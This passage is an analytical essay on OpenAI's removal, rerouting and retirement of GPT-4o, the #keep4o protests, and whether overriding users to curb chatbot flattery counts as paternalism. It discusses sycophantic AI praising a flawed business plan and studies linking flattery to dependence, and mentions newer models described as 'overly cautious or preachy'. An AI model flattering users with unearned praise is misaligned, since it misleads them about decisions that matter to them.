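OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told Heath in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (The Verge, August 2025) that most of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only ever used the default model, found the model menu overwhelming, and had consistently asked OpenAI to choose for them. "It definitely wasn't a cost thing," Turley added.

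Simplicity is a weak reason for removing GPT-4o, because OpenAI could have spared people the choice by making GPT-5 the default and putting the older models behind a setting. It did something close to this on 12 August, when it returned GPT-4o to the paid menu and hid o3 and GPT-4.1 behind a switch marked "Show additional models". Simplicity does benefit users, so one could call the removal a mild override of people who liked having a menu.

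Concern for users' welfare explains the removal even less well. OpenAI withdrew o3, a reasoning model, on the same day, which a worry about flattery or dependency would not explain. The stronger evidence is that it restored GPT-4o to paying users within five days. If OpenAI had believed the model was harming people, it would have had no reason to think a subscription protected them, and it would have worried most about heavy users, who have the most reason to subscribe.

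The role of cost is less certain. Turley's denial is clear, and OpenAI's other statements don't contradict it for GPT-4o. But Altman said GPT-4.5 would return only for subscribers to Pro, the more expensive plan, because it "costs a lot of GPUs", so expense did affect which models people got back. Some users also suspected that the new router was sending them to cheaper models. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only to paying customers, as one would expect if it had no welfare objection to the model but did not want to serve it free to hundreds of millions of people. This is an inference from OpenAI's conduct, which would also fit a wish to keep the free product simple.

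The August removal was therefore mostly a product decision that went badly. Altman conceded that it went badly, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. The removal is a weak test of whether developers may protect users from flattery, because protection was at most a minor motive.

### The diversion of sensitive conversations

The next change came closer to an override. On 2 September 2025 OpenAI announced that a router would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Later that month people who had chosen GPT-4o noticed replies that did not sound like it. On 27 September Turley confirmed that OpenAI had begun testing such a system (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025). When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model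 or to a version of GPT-5 designed to handle these topics with extra care.

Turley added that the router judged each message separately, that the switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Turley said the aim was to deliver answers in line with the Model Spec. The routing may also have lowered OpenAI's legal risk. Outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision, because a measure that prevents harm to users also prevents lawsuits over that harm.

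This meets the definition of an override. These users had picked GPT-4o from a menu, many of them after campaigning to get it back. To protect them, OpenAI substituted another model in the conversations where many of them valued GPT-4o most. By the end of September it knew that they disliked this, since Turley's statement opened by referring to their strong reactions, but OpenAI continued the substitution.

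The disclosure was poor for a measure like this. OpenAI deserves some credit for announcing the policy three weeks earlier, but users had to suspect a switch before they would think to ask about it. Altman had said in August that ChatGPT would begin to show which model was answering. Someone who confides in what they think is GPT-4o and gets a more guarded reply may well conclude that they said something wrong.

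### The final retirement

OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move uses such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said this feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had better personalities and more controls over tone. OpenAI now wanted to concentrate on the models that most people used, given these improvements and the fact that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It acknowledged that the loss would frustrate some users and that its newer models could still be "overly cautious or preachy".

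The notice contains nothing about harm, but OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model* summarises a February 2026 Wall Street Journal report in which sources said OpenAI had scrapped GPT-4o partly because it struggled to contain the model's potential for harmful outcomes. By then the company also faced 13 consolidated lawsuits over the model. In November 2025, roon, an OpenAI employee, had called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and written "I hope it dies soon" in a since-deleted post that Wu records.

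If the newspaper's sources are right, the retirement was partly an override that OpenAI presented as routine. Users can only contest a reason they know about. They can offer to pay more for a model if they are told that few people use it, and they can ask for evidence or offer to accept the risk if they are told that it is dangerous.

OpenAI's treatment of other customers doesn't settle which motive was stronger. Organisations on its business and education plans kept GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and it stayed available through the API for longer. OpenAI would not have done this if it had thought the model dangerous to everyone, but it might have if it was worried about lonely people confiding in a chatbot late at night, since few of them would do so through an employer's account.

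Altman had promised plenty of notice before retiring GPT-4o, but users got 15 days. Platformer had argued in August for at least several months. Even Daring Fireball considered some advance notice reasonable, especially for paying customers, though it had little sympathy for people attached to a chatbot and thought it unreasonable to demand permanent access. OpenAI has since given more notice for models that inspired less devotion. According to its *Model Release Notes* for May 2026, it gave users 30 days before retiring GPT-4.5 and 90 days before retiring o3.

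The move to a successor was less permanent than OpenAI implied in its January notice. OpenAI had credited two models with carrying over GPT-4o's warmth, but it retired one of them, GPT-5.1, on 11 March, so anyone who had settled on it had to move again within a month.

Fortune (2026) reported that some people were trying to keep GPT-4o by using the API to set up their own versions on their computers. But on 17 February, OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the API model that had tracked the version in ChatGPT. Wu found that by August 2026 the newest GPT-4o version still available in the API dated from November 2024, so people who rebuilt their companion this way were talking to an earlier version than the one they had lost.

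Other users left ChatGPT. *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* (2026), from Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, describes Brandie, a teacher in Texas who moved the memories of her AI companion, Daniel, to Anthropic's Claude. She cancelled her $20 ChatGPT subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's top plan.

### What the 0.1% figure measures

OpenAI's figure understates how popular GPT-4o was among the people who could choose it. Since August 2025 only paying users had been able to select the model, but the figure is a share of all users, most of whom did not have that option. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Readers would need the share among subscribers, which OpenAI did not give.

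Even that share would understate how many people liked GPT-4o. New conversations opened in a GPT-5 model unless the user changed it, and Turley had said that most people never leave the default. After September, users who chose GPT-4o could still be given another model in emotional conversations, so its admirers had less reason to choose it. The people who most objected to losing GPT-4o in August may also have cancelled their subscriptions by January.

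The same caution applies to evidence on the other side. GPT-4o was also used so widely before August 2025 in large part because it was the default, as Willison noted at the time, so its usage does not show that hundreds of millions of people preferred it. Turley reported that ChatGPT use rose after the GPT-5 launch, but publicity, free access to a reasoning model, or satisfaction could explain the increase.

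The number of users affected also doesn't show how much each person lost. Sources multiplied 0.1% by ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users to get roughly 800,000 people. The calculation is loose because OpenAI's figure was for daily choices, but it gives the right order of magnitude, and no company would call a group that size trivial in another setting. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who was part of this group, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account explains why some people reacted with fury to a low usage figure, though it does not prove that another model would have done worse.

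The 0.1% figure supports OpenAI's claim that keeping GPT-4o served few people. It is weak evidence of what users in general would have preferred, and no evidence that the people who still chose GPT-4o were better off without it.

### What the protesters said they had lost

Three researchers have counted online reactions to the change. Lai (*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, 2026) and Wu collected posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Naito (*The GPT-4o Shock*, 2025) searched X, Reddit and YouTube for reactions in the first two days.

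| | Lai | Naito | Wu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,482, from 381 accounts | 150 | 61,846, from 6,270 accounts |
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | 8–9 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Language | English | 74 Japanese, 76 English | 38 languages |
| Coding | Two researchers, with word lists for claims about rights | The author and GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-4o mini, using the author's categories |
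| Attachment or relationship | 27% of posts | 78% of Japanese posts, 38% of English posts | 37% of posts that gave a reason |

The figures in the last row use different definitions and denominators, so they should not be read as a trend. They do indicate that attachment was a leading theme in all three collections, but far from the only one. In Lai's collection, 13% of posts described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 6% expressed both this dependence and attachment. Well over half of the posts fitted none of Lai's ten categories, which is normal for a hashtag with many slogans.

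Lai concludes that the forced removal of GPT-4o turned private grievances into a protest about rights. She scored each post from 0 to 3 for how strongly it described a loss of choice, and checked separately whether it used the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions. Of the 31 posts with coercive words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also used that language, compared with 14.9% of the 1,410 posts with the lowest scores. Expressions of grief and betrayal were about equally common in the two groups, at 12.9% and 13.6%.

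The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The 51.6% represents 16 posts, and with an average of four posts per account, a handful of people could have written many of them. Another 41 posts explicitly mentioned a loss of choice without using coercive words, and 14.6% of them made claims about rights, a rate no higher than the lowest group's. If losing a choice were enough to make people talk about rights, these posts should have shown some increase. The result may mostly reflect that people who write "forced" also tend to write "rights". Lai treats the threshold as suggestive and the whole analysis as correlational.

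Wu's much larger collection better supports the view that procedure mattered. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31% the model's style and the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights or fair treatment, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. A post could have two reasons, but about a third of those that cited rights gave no other. Of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, 46% called for OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% that called for access to GPT-4o. A fifth objected to routing and similar interference with the model's behaviour, and barely 1% called for compensation.

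These percentages may change. Wu had tested the reliability of the coding only for reasons, on 200 posts, using five AI models and one human coder, who agreed moderately well. Wu had not yet tested the coding of demands. The timing also matters, because posting peaked around the February retirement, after people had spent months arguing about routing and reading each other's arguments, and by then the talk of accountability was partly the language of an organised campaign.

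Naito's comparison suggests that English-speaking Reddit users may not represent all users. Japanese posts were about twice as likely as English ones to express attachment, while English posts contained more insults, jokes and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the gap to a more interdependent sense of self in Japanese culture, but did not measure that. Some of the gap could have come from the search terms or from differences in who uses X in each country. Each post also received only one category, so a joke that hid grief would have counted only as a joke.

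None of these samples represents ChatGPT's users, and none of the three researchers claims that it does. The 6,270 posters in Wu's sample would be under 1% of the 800,000 people in Heath's estimate, even if all of them still used GPT-4o. People who liked GPT-5, or barely noticed the change, had no reason to post under #keep4o. A few of the posts may also have been written by AI. Roon remarked in August that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages begging OpenAI for its return. Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated, while Lai kept posts from automated accounts.

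### Whether the newer models were colder

Many protesters said the model's character had changed. One user Lai quotes said GPT-5 tended to deflect blame and ignore people's emotions, and added, "I don't care if your new model is smarter." Others felt patronised, though the best-known complaint of this kind was about OpenAI rather than the model. That user compared the company to a tyrannical parent who pulls away the plate and says, "No, you don't know what you want. I know what you want!"

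*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) tested whether the newer models really had less empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 ten-message conversations on subjects such as grief, panic attacks, self-harm and romantic attachment to a chatbot. The researchers ran each conversation five times with GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which produced 2,100 replies, and an automated judge scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six scales.

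Average scores for empathy were almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, the average score for recognising a crisis rose from 8.41 to 9.20, while the average for avoiding unsafe advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. The differences were larger in some cases. When a 17-year-old began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But with a user suffering panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for avoiding unsafe advice and GPT-5-mini scored 7.64.

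Keeman and Keeman's study can't support its conclusion that people misidentified what they had lost. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that most protesters were complaining about, and they used the API, which lacks ChatGPT's memory and router. They also instructed every model to be "warm, helpful, and honest", so they didn't measure how warm each model is without that instruction. A product of the first author's company, rather than a human, rated the replies. Its empathy scale gave credit for validation, and most scores were so close to the maximum that there was little room for differences to appear.

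Another limitation of the study is that it measures clinical attunement, which leaves out much of what people mean by warmth, such as long, playful replies full of exclamation marks. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o was more erratic and that people remembered its best moments. This is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it, and o4-mini did not attract a following even though its empathy scores varied more than GPT-4o's.

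The study does establish that complaints of coldness are a poor guide to safety. In these scripted conversations, the newer model was better at detecting danger and somewhat worse at declining to give advice, and a user could easily have noticed neither change. OpenAI accepted that GPT-5's manner needed work. Turley said in August that the company was adding GPT-4o's warmth to it, and Altman wanted the result to be less annoying to most users than GPT-4o.

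### Choice, warmth and flattery

Suppose the café owner had spent that summer discussing her plan with GPT-4o. On 8 August she opens the same conversation and gets a short reply that questions her estimate of 200 customers a day. She can no longer choose her old model, and the new one sounds brisk and doesn't praise a budget that leaves out wages. If she complains that ChatGPT has turned cold, she may mean any of these changes, and she may not know which one bothers her. OpenAI made them all at once and then, for subscribers, reversed them all at once, so the outcry and the relief that followed don't show how much each change mattered.

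Lost choice is the part of the complaint with the best evidence. People complained about it explicitly, many of Wu's posts gave no other reason, and the subscriber with eight models had clearly lost more than compliments. Protests also resumed when users could still select GPT-4o but were sometimes routed to another model, so the option to select it was not enough. OpenAI accepted this part of the complaint fastest, perhaps because it could do so without deciding whether GPT-4o was good for users.

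There is also good evidence that users lost warmth in the switch, though almost all of it comes from their own accounts. Offering warmth in another model did not end the protest. Posting peaked in February, when users could already choose friendlier styles in GPT-5.2. That model's warmth may have been a poor imitation of GPT-4o's, or users may have missed being agreed with. They may also have missed one particular companion with a shared history, like the user in Lai's study who wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui".

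The studies offer almost no evidence on that last possibility because none of them measured it. Lai, Naito and Wu had no separate category for flattery, and Keeman and Keeman had no scale for it. OpenAI measured how often its models flattered users, but published nothing on how many users noticed the drop or minded it. Protesters would also be unlikely to mention it, since people who see that praise is unearned have less reason to miss it. Daring Fireball described GPT-4o's enthusiasm as transparently phony and expressed surprise that so many people had thought it sincere.

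The backlash shows that people liked GPT-4o for a mix of reasons, including its friendly manner and the ability to choose their model, both of which OpenAI set about restoring. It doesn't show how much sycophancy mattered, though some critics assumed users were demanding it and many protesters insisted it had nothing to do with their complaints. A developer that wants to override users' satisfaction for their own good therefore has to show that what it removes is what harms them.

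## Deciding whether an override is paternalism

Even if a developer can show that flattery harms people, users may reply that their choices are none of its business. The protester who likened OpenAI to a tyrannical parent was making this complaint, which philosophers discuss as paternalism. Any product change needs a reason, but a paternalistic one also needs an explanation of why a company may decide for adults. Such a change may still be justified. Begon observes in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that even most opponents of paternalism consider it presumptively wrong rather than always wrong.

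### Interference, consent and motive

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, he proposes that one party acts paternalistically towards another when three conditions hold:

- The act, or the failure to act, interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
- The person has not consented to it.
- The only reason for it is a belief that it will make the person better off, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

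Dworkin calls interference the trickiest of these conditions to pin down. Threats and lies clearly qualify, and so does withholding information that someone has a right to. A less clear case is a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no apparent interference with that child's liberty. Many decisions about chatbots resemble this case, because users rarely have a right to a particular answer or model.

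Lack of consent is easier to establish because it does not require a refusal. People who don't know what a company is doing to their conversations have not consented, even if they haven't objected. A request in advance does count as consent. Cornell, in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015), gives the classic example of Odysseus, who told his sailors to tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens. The ChatGPT user in OpenAI's example who asks for help resisting sweets has also consented in advance. Cornell is wary of extending this to implied consent, or to what people would agree to under better conditions, because people typically do not consent to the paternalism they complain about. A developer extends it in this way if it treats acceptance of its terms of service as consent to be protected from flattery.

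Dworkin asks whether the condition about motive is too strong, since people often act for several reasons. Companies nearly always do, so if "only" is taken literally, they would hardly ever be paternalistic. It is more useful to call a decision paternalistic to the extent that concern for users' own good moved the people who made it.

### Substituted judgment and distrust

Other philosophers think paternalism is wrong because of the attitude behind it. On Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Cornell quotes, I act paternalistically towards you if I substitute my judgment or agency for yours, on a matter that concerns your interests or is properly yours to control, because I think mine is better in some respect. I can do this without restricting your liberty or trying to benefit you, and I can do it by failing to act. For example, someone who takes over a colleague's question at a seminar to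 phrase it properly may be acting paternalistically.

*Identity Threat*, a post on a London School of Economics blog, illustrates why paternalism offends people. Tina thinks she is better than Ursula at choosing a course of education, so she influences the decision about where Ursula will study. Ursula may admit that Tina knows more about education and still resent the interference, because the choice was Ursula's to make. Likewise, a developer can't answer the charge of paternalism by proving that it understands sycophancy better than its users do.

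Jonathan Quong defines paternalism as acting on a negative judgment about another person's (B's) ability to make the right decision or manage a situation for their own good, "assuming B has the relevant information" (quoted in Sládeček, 2024, *What is wrong with anti-paternalism?*). Quong objects that such acts treat adults as if they could not form, revise and pursue their own view of a good life, and so deny that they are free and equal, but he allows that paternalism can sometimes be justified.

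The clause about information matters a great deal for chatbots, because most users have no way to tell how training on ratings has shaped an answer. A developer that steps in because users lack a fact has not judged them incompetent. But it can use this defence only until it has had a chance to tell them. If it could easily explain the problem but acts without doing so, it presumably doubts what users would do with the explanation.

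Quong's account is less helpful for judging how serious the wrong is. Sládeček discusses two cases from another critic, Birks. One person spends all day counting blades of grass, and another takes pills that improve their counting but could kill them. Intervening would show equal distrust of both people, yet most of us would be much more willing to take away the pills. By the same reasoning, a developer has a stronger case for overriding users out of concern about their delusions than about their vanity, even if both overrides show equal distrust.

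Cornell thinks that, whatever its motive, paternalism is objectionable because it implies that the other person can't judge what is good for them, and that it can insult people without anyone intending it to. He compares two husbands of an overworked woman. One cancels her Friday meeting and all but drags her off to go sailing, which she loves. The other never forces anything, but he hides her BlackBerry and doesn't pass on phone messages. The second husband is less coercive but more insulting, because his constant steering implies that she generally can't run her own life.

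### Mill's objection and Feinberg's line

Most objections to paternalism come from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Dworkin, in *Paternalism* (1972), starts from its central principle, that people may interfere with an adult's liberty only to protect others, and finds two arguments for it in Mill. The first, a utilitarian one, is that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, so interference tends to do more harm than good. Dworkin points out that this can establish only a presumption against interference, which good evidence could overturn. The second is that free choice has value in itself. Mill wrote that a man's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", a claim that evidence about outcomes cannot refute.

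Psychologists' findings about bias and weakness of will weaken the general claim that people judge best for themselves. Sládeček argues that the claim still holds for harmless activities that suit a person's temperament, such as collecting stamps, or counting blades of grass for fifteen minutes a day. It also seems to hold for somebody who ends a bad day with twenty minutes of compliments from a chatbot. It held for the café owner too, until she began relying on the compliments to decide about a lease.

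Mill objected to compelling people for their own good, but accepted reasoning or pleading with them. A software company can't fine or imprison anyone, so his principle applies only loosely to it. The principle applies best where a company removes a choice or makes it ineffective.

Joel Feinberg drew a line between soft and hard paternalism that lets most people accept Mill's objection without accepting all its consequences. Soft paternalists respect voluntary choices, however harmful to the chooser, but will protect people from choices that are not voluntary. In Mill's example, a man is about to cross a dangerous bridge and nobody can warn him in a language he understands. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and then let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist might stop him anyway. (Some authors use "soft" in another sense, for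 helping people reach goals they have set themselves.)

As Begon summarises Feinberg, a choice is voluntary only if it is free of coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, emotional disturbance, mistaken reasoning and lack of careful thought. If the café owner wrongly believes that her chatbot has assessed her budget and found it sound, she is ignorant of a relevant fact, and a soft paternalist may correct her. If she knows that it hasn't assessed the budget and wants the praise anyway, only a hard paternalist would refuse to give it.

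Feinberg accepted that voluntariness comes in degrees, so the threshold for a voluntary choice is open to abuse. Few people using a chatbot late at night are calm, informed and careful, so a developer could use soft paternalism to excuse almost any interference. Begon warns that whoever sets the threshold may build in their mistrust of certain groups, or of people who make certain choices. This could easily happen to people attached to a chatbot, because many observers find the attachment strange and may assume that nobody could have chosen it freely. Other critics complain that soft paternalism allows too little interference, because it puts no limit on the harm people may do to themselves once their choice is voluntary.

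### Five acts compared

The table applies these accounts to five things a developer might do, assuming in each case that the developer acts for the users' own good. The last column shows whether each act would be soft or hard paternalism, if it counts as paternalism at all.

| Act | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Quong | Soft or hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A franker default with a switch | No, if users can find the switch | Slightly, if the developer knows they prefer the warmer version | Only if the developer distrusts informed users | Soft |
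| Refusing empty praise on request | Doubtful, unless the developer had promised it | Yes | Yes | Hard, if the user knows it is empty |
| Silently routing an emotional chat | Yes | Yes | Yes, if users who know the risks are routed too | Soft for users in crisis, hard for the rest |
| A reminder to take a break | No | No, since the user still decides | Depends on why the developer sends it | Soft |
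| Retiring a favourite model | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Hard for informed, voluntary users |

**The franker default.** In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dworkin writes that a warning label on a cigarette packet does not interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy. A default that users can easily change is no worse. But Tsai argues that even offering people reasons can be paternalistic, if it comes from distrust of their capacity to recognise or weigh those reasons. Cornell agrees, and gives the example of politely reciting nutritional information to the queue at McDonald's. A reply to Tsai, *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), accepts that persuasion can be objectionable, but holds that it is wrong because it goes against the person's will. By that test, developers may make an assistant frank with a user who has expressed no wish, but it should not continue after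 she has asked it to stop.

Dworkin's conditions differ most from the other two accounts when a chatbot refuses to give praise. Under his conditions, the café owner has no claim to a chatbot's compliments unless the developer has given her one, just as the child had no claim to the inheritance. OpenAI arguably has given her one, because its Model Spec lets users lift the rule against sycophancy by asking. Anthropic has never promised insincere praise. For Shiffrin and Quong, a promise makes no difference, since either way the developer has overruled the café owner's decision about how to spend her evening because it thinks she decided badly.

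**The silent routing** is the most clearly objectionable override on all three accounts. Users selected GPT-4o but got a different model, and ChatGPT told them only if they asked. OpenAI could reply that it distrusted GPT-4o, not the users. That would be a good answer to Quong if OpenAI had explained what GPT-4o got wrong and let people decide. But it kept routing people who knew about the policy and objected to it.

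OpenAI has a partial defence under Feinberg's line, since emotional disturbance can make a choice less than voluntary. But a soft paternalist who stops the man at the bridge lets him go once he shows that he understands, and OpenAI's router gave users no similar way to confirm their choice. It reacted to sensitive and emotional topics, so a widow talking calmly about her husband's death could lose the model she had chosen. She would also have reason to feel insulted, because on Cornell's account paternalism is more insulting when it singles out a group than when it applies to everybody.

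Whether a break reminder is paternalistic depends mostly on its wording and the reason for it. Telling a user that two hours have passed gives her a fact, while suggesting that she see some friends implies that she is managing her life badly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) recommends that users start and control any timers and session limits themselves, which would make them consensual and therefore not paternalistic. But the same study reports that people who become dependent often fail to recognise it. The people who most need a limit are then the least likely to set one, so a developer that wants to reach them will have to send some reminders that nobody requested.

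Dworkin discusses a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, and leaves open whether she limits his liberty. A developer that withdraws its own model is in much the same position. On accounts that look to motive, whether the withdrawal is paternalistic depends on the developer's reason. Cornell imagines a host who serves no dessert. This is paternalistic if she thinks her guests are getting fat, but not if she is saving money. Serving the dessert and then taking it away because of their weight would be worse still. By this standard, the August 2025 removal of GPT-4o was hardly paternalistic, and the February 2026 retirement was partly so if worries about harm contributed to it.

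Cornell doubts that groups have a single motive. Some legislators vote for motorcycle helmet laws to protect riders and others to save on healthcare, and OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o may have been just as mixed. He would instead ask what an act expresses, given the justifications available for it. Outsiders can apply that test more easily, but it also helps a company with both kinds of reason appear respectful by announcing only the one unrelated to protecting users. People inside the company know why they want the change, so they should judge it by their motives.

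### The seller's freedom

Developers can argue in several ways that an override was not paternalistic. The simplest argument is that a company may choose what it sells, just as a bakery can choose not to stock doughnuts without being accused of paternalism.

This reply best fits cases where a company retires a model. It also covers some refusals to give empty praise, since a company may refuse for its own sake, to keep its product from getting a reputation for flattery. It is a fairly strong reply to Dworkin because it shows that users had no claim to what they lost.

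The argument that a developer is free to sell what it likes is weaker against Shiffrin's and Quong's motive-based accounts of paternalism. The dinner host was also free not to serve dessert, but her motive was still paternalistic. A developer that explains a change as good for users has given a reason other than its freedom, and users may judge it on that reason.

The reply does not cover silent routing. A developer may stop offering a model, but it may not secretly give users a different model from the one they chose because they seem distressed. The reply also does not excuse broken promises. OpenAI was free to retire GPT-4o, but Altman had promised users plenty of notice.

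### The duty of honesty

A developer can also say that it owes users honesty whether or not honesty benefits them. A doctor who believes this will not lie to a patient even when a lie would do the patient good, so she is not telling the truth for the patient's benefit. Dworkin supports the underlying idea in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He holds that because the function of an assertion is to give evidence of what the speaker believes, a lie always has something wrong with it, though other reasons may outweigh that wrong.

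This is the best reply for a model that declines to call a bad plan good. The developer has not replaced the café owner's view of her interest with its own, because it has not acted on any view of her interest. The reply is also a good defence of a default under which praise reflects the model's assessment. Developers intend people to rely on what a chatbot tells them, which makes a policy of false praise dishonest regardless of the dispute over whether chatbots believe anything.

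But honesty requires much less than frankness. A model that praises the menu and doesn't mention the budget hasn't lied, at least if the user asked only for the good points. A duty of honesty therefore can't justify volunteering criticism, adopting a cooler tone, sending reminders or retiring a model, and it counts heavily against silent routing.

The reply also works only for developers that treat honesty as a duty in their other decisions. Anthropic can use it, since its constitution rules out even white lies. OpenAI can't easily claim to owe frankness to the people who use a business's app, because its October 2025 Model Spec lets the business turn frankness off.

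### Harm to other people

Mill's principle allows interference to protect others, so an override isn't paternalistic if that is the developer's real aim. Flattery can affect people other than the user. A man who asks a chatbot whether he was right to shout at his sister may get an answer that persuades him not to apologize. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic models made people less willing to repair such conflicts.

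The reply that an override protects other people applies when a model is franker by default, or refuses to take the user's side, in conversations about partners, relatives and colleagues. It could also apply to routing when a user seems likely to hurt somebody. It does not apply to conversations about a poem or a private grief, or to a long evening of chat, and a reminder to take a break protects hardly anyone but the user. A developer that relies on this reply should therefore limit the override to conversations where other people have something at stake. If the developer applies it to all conversations, it is probably acting for another reason.

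A developer could try to extend the reply to indirect costs, such as the café owner's unpaid suppliers or the burden on health services. Cornell considers the same argument for requiring motorcycle helmets and finds that it removes none of the insult, because the state would be telling riders that it still expects them to choose badly and cares only because the rest of us pay for it. The sister's case is different because the flattery harms her directly, so the developer can object to it without any opinion on whether the man is good at looking after himself.

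### The lack of a neutral default

Defenders of nudging (steering people's choices without removing options) often argue that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put some food at eye level, so it may as well put the healthy food there. A developer can make the same argument, since every chatbot has some default level of warmth.

Cornell answers that the critic objects to the cafeteria acting as if it knows what is good for her, not to influence itself. She would be content if it arranged the food at random or in whatever way was easiest. This is a good answer for cafeterias but a weaker one for chatbots. Nobody would want a chatbot whose manner was random, and the easiest method is to train it on users' ratings, which can amplify even a mild preference for flattery. A developer that declines to judge what is good for users still has to decide how heavily to train on their ratings,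 which determines how much the model flatters.

The argument therefore shows that setting a default is not paternalistic in itself. It doesn't show which default to set, and a developer could still choose one out of contempt for its users' judgment. It also applies only where somebody has to choose for people who have not chosen. A user who asks for praise, picks GPT-4o from a menu, or turns reminders off has chosen. In those cases the developer doesn't have to rely on its own judgment, because it can do as the user asked.

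### Flattery that the user asks for

The hardest case for a developer is a user who knowingly asks for flattery. Suppose the café owner writes, "I know the budget has holes in it. Tell me I'm a genius anyway, I need cheering up." The praise would not deceive her, so it seems that a developer that refuses cannot appeal to the duty of honesty, its best defence.

One possible answer, which Dworkin accepts, is that a lie remains wrong even when the listener sees through it, because the speaker has still misused assertion. But on his definition, a liar must intend the listener to believe the statement, or at least to believe that the speaker does. A model that answers this message has no reason to expect either, since she has told it what she knows. Its reply is closer to a line in a play than to a lie. Anthropic's standard leaves room for such a reply, since Claude's constitution rules out sincerely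 telling her that a bad plan is good, and this exchange is not sincere.

A better answer is that she may later be unable to tell which answers are flattery, for example if the chatbot remembers her request and is still calling her a genius in June, when she asks whether to sign the lease. She might also forward the praise to an investor who doesn't know she asked for it. These are good reasons to treat the request as covering one conversation and to answer plainly when she later asks a serious question, but not to refuse her tonight.

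Flattery may also influence people who recognise it. She might feel a little surer of the café each time she is flattered, though she would deny it. Whether this happens is an empirical question, but even if it does, Feinberg would let her take the risk once she understood it, because it is her own life. A soft paternalist may warn her about the effect and ask once whether she would also like a real assessment.

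A developer that still refuses after that is a hard paternalist, unless it simply does not want to sell flattery. It should tell her which reason applies, because she can dispute a judgment about her own good, but if the company just dislikes flattery, her only option is to use another chatbot.

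## Working out what the user's interest is

A user can dispute a developer's judgment about her own good only if the developer can explain what it thinks her good consists of. Nearly every theory of interest supports mentioning the wages to the café owner, because she wants to keep her savings, would be miserable without them and is wrong about her budget. The theories give different answers about people whom flattery does not obviously harm.

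Suppose a retired bus driver has moved to a town where he knows nobody. He spends an hour every evening telling a chatbot stories about his old routes, and it tells him they are marvellous. He looks forward to this all day. The developer is considering a model that would stay friendly but admit that some of the stories drag, and would sometimes ask whether he has met his neighbours. To decide whether the new model would be better for him, the developer needs a theory of well-being, the philosophers' term for what is ultimately good for a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts such theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective lists.

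### Pleasure over time

Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. By that measure, unearned praise is worth as much as earned praise if it feels the same, so the bus driver benefits from his hour of praise. The developer must weigh that benefit against the pleasures it displaces, such as those of friendships he might have made out of boredom, and the hurt of learning that the chatbot praises everybody. These are hard to estimate. For example, an hour of praise might leave him cheerful enough to talk to his neighbours, or so content that he doesn't bother.

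Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known objection to hedonism. The machine would give you any experience you valued, such as writing a great novel, and you would not know that you were on it. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. The bus driver's case is similar on a smaller scale, since he feels like an admired storyteller although no person has heard his stories. Hedonists can reply that we distrust the machine out of habit, and that the habit is useful because people get more pleasure from activities they value for their own sake. The dispute is unresolved, so a developer can't assume that the driver's hollow pleasure does him no good.

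### The desires he has

On a desire theory, he is better off when he gets what he wants, regardless of how he feels. The chatbot gives him what he wants if that is to pass an hour pleasantly, but probably not if he wants somebody to enjoy his stories, however pleased he is. He may never have asked himself which of these he wants.

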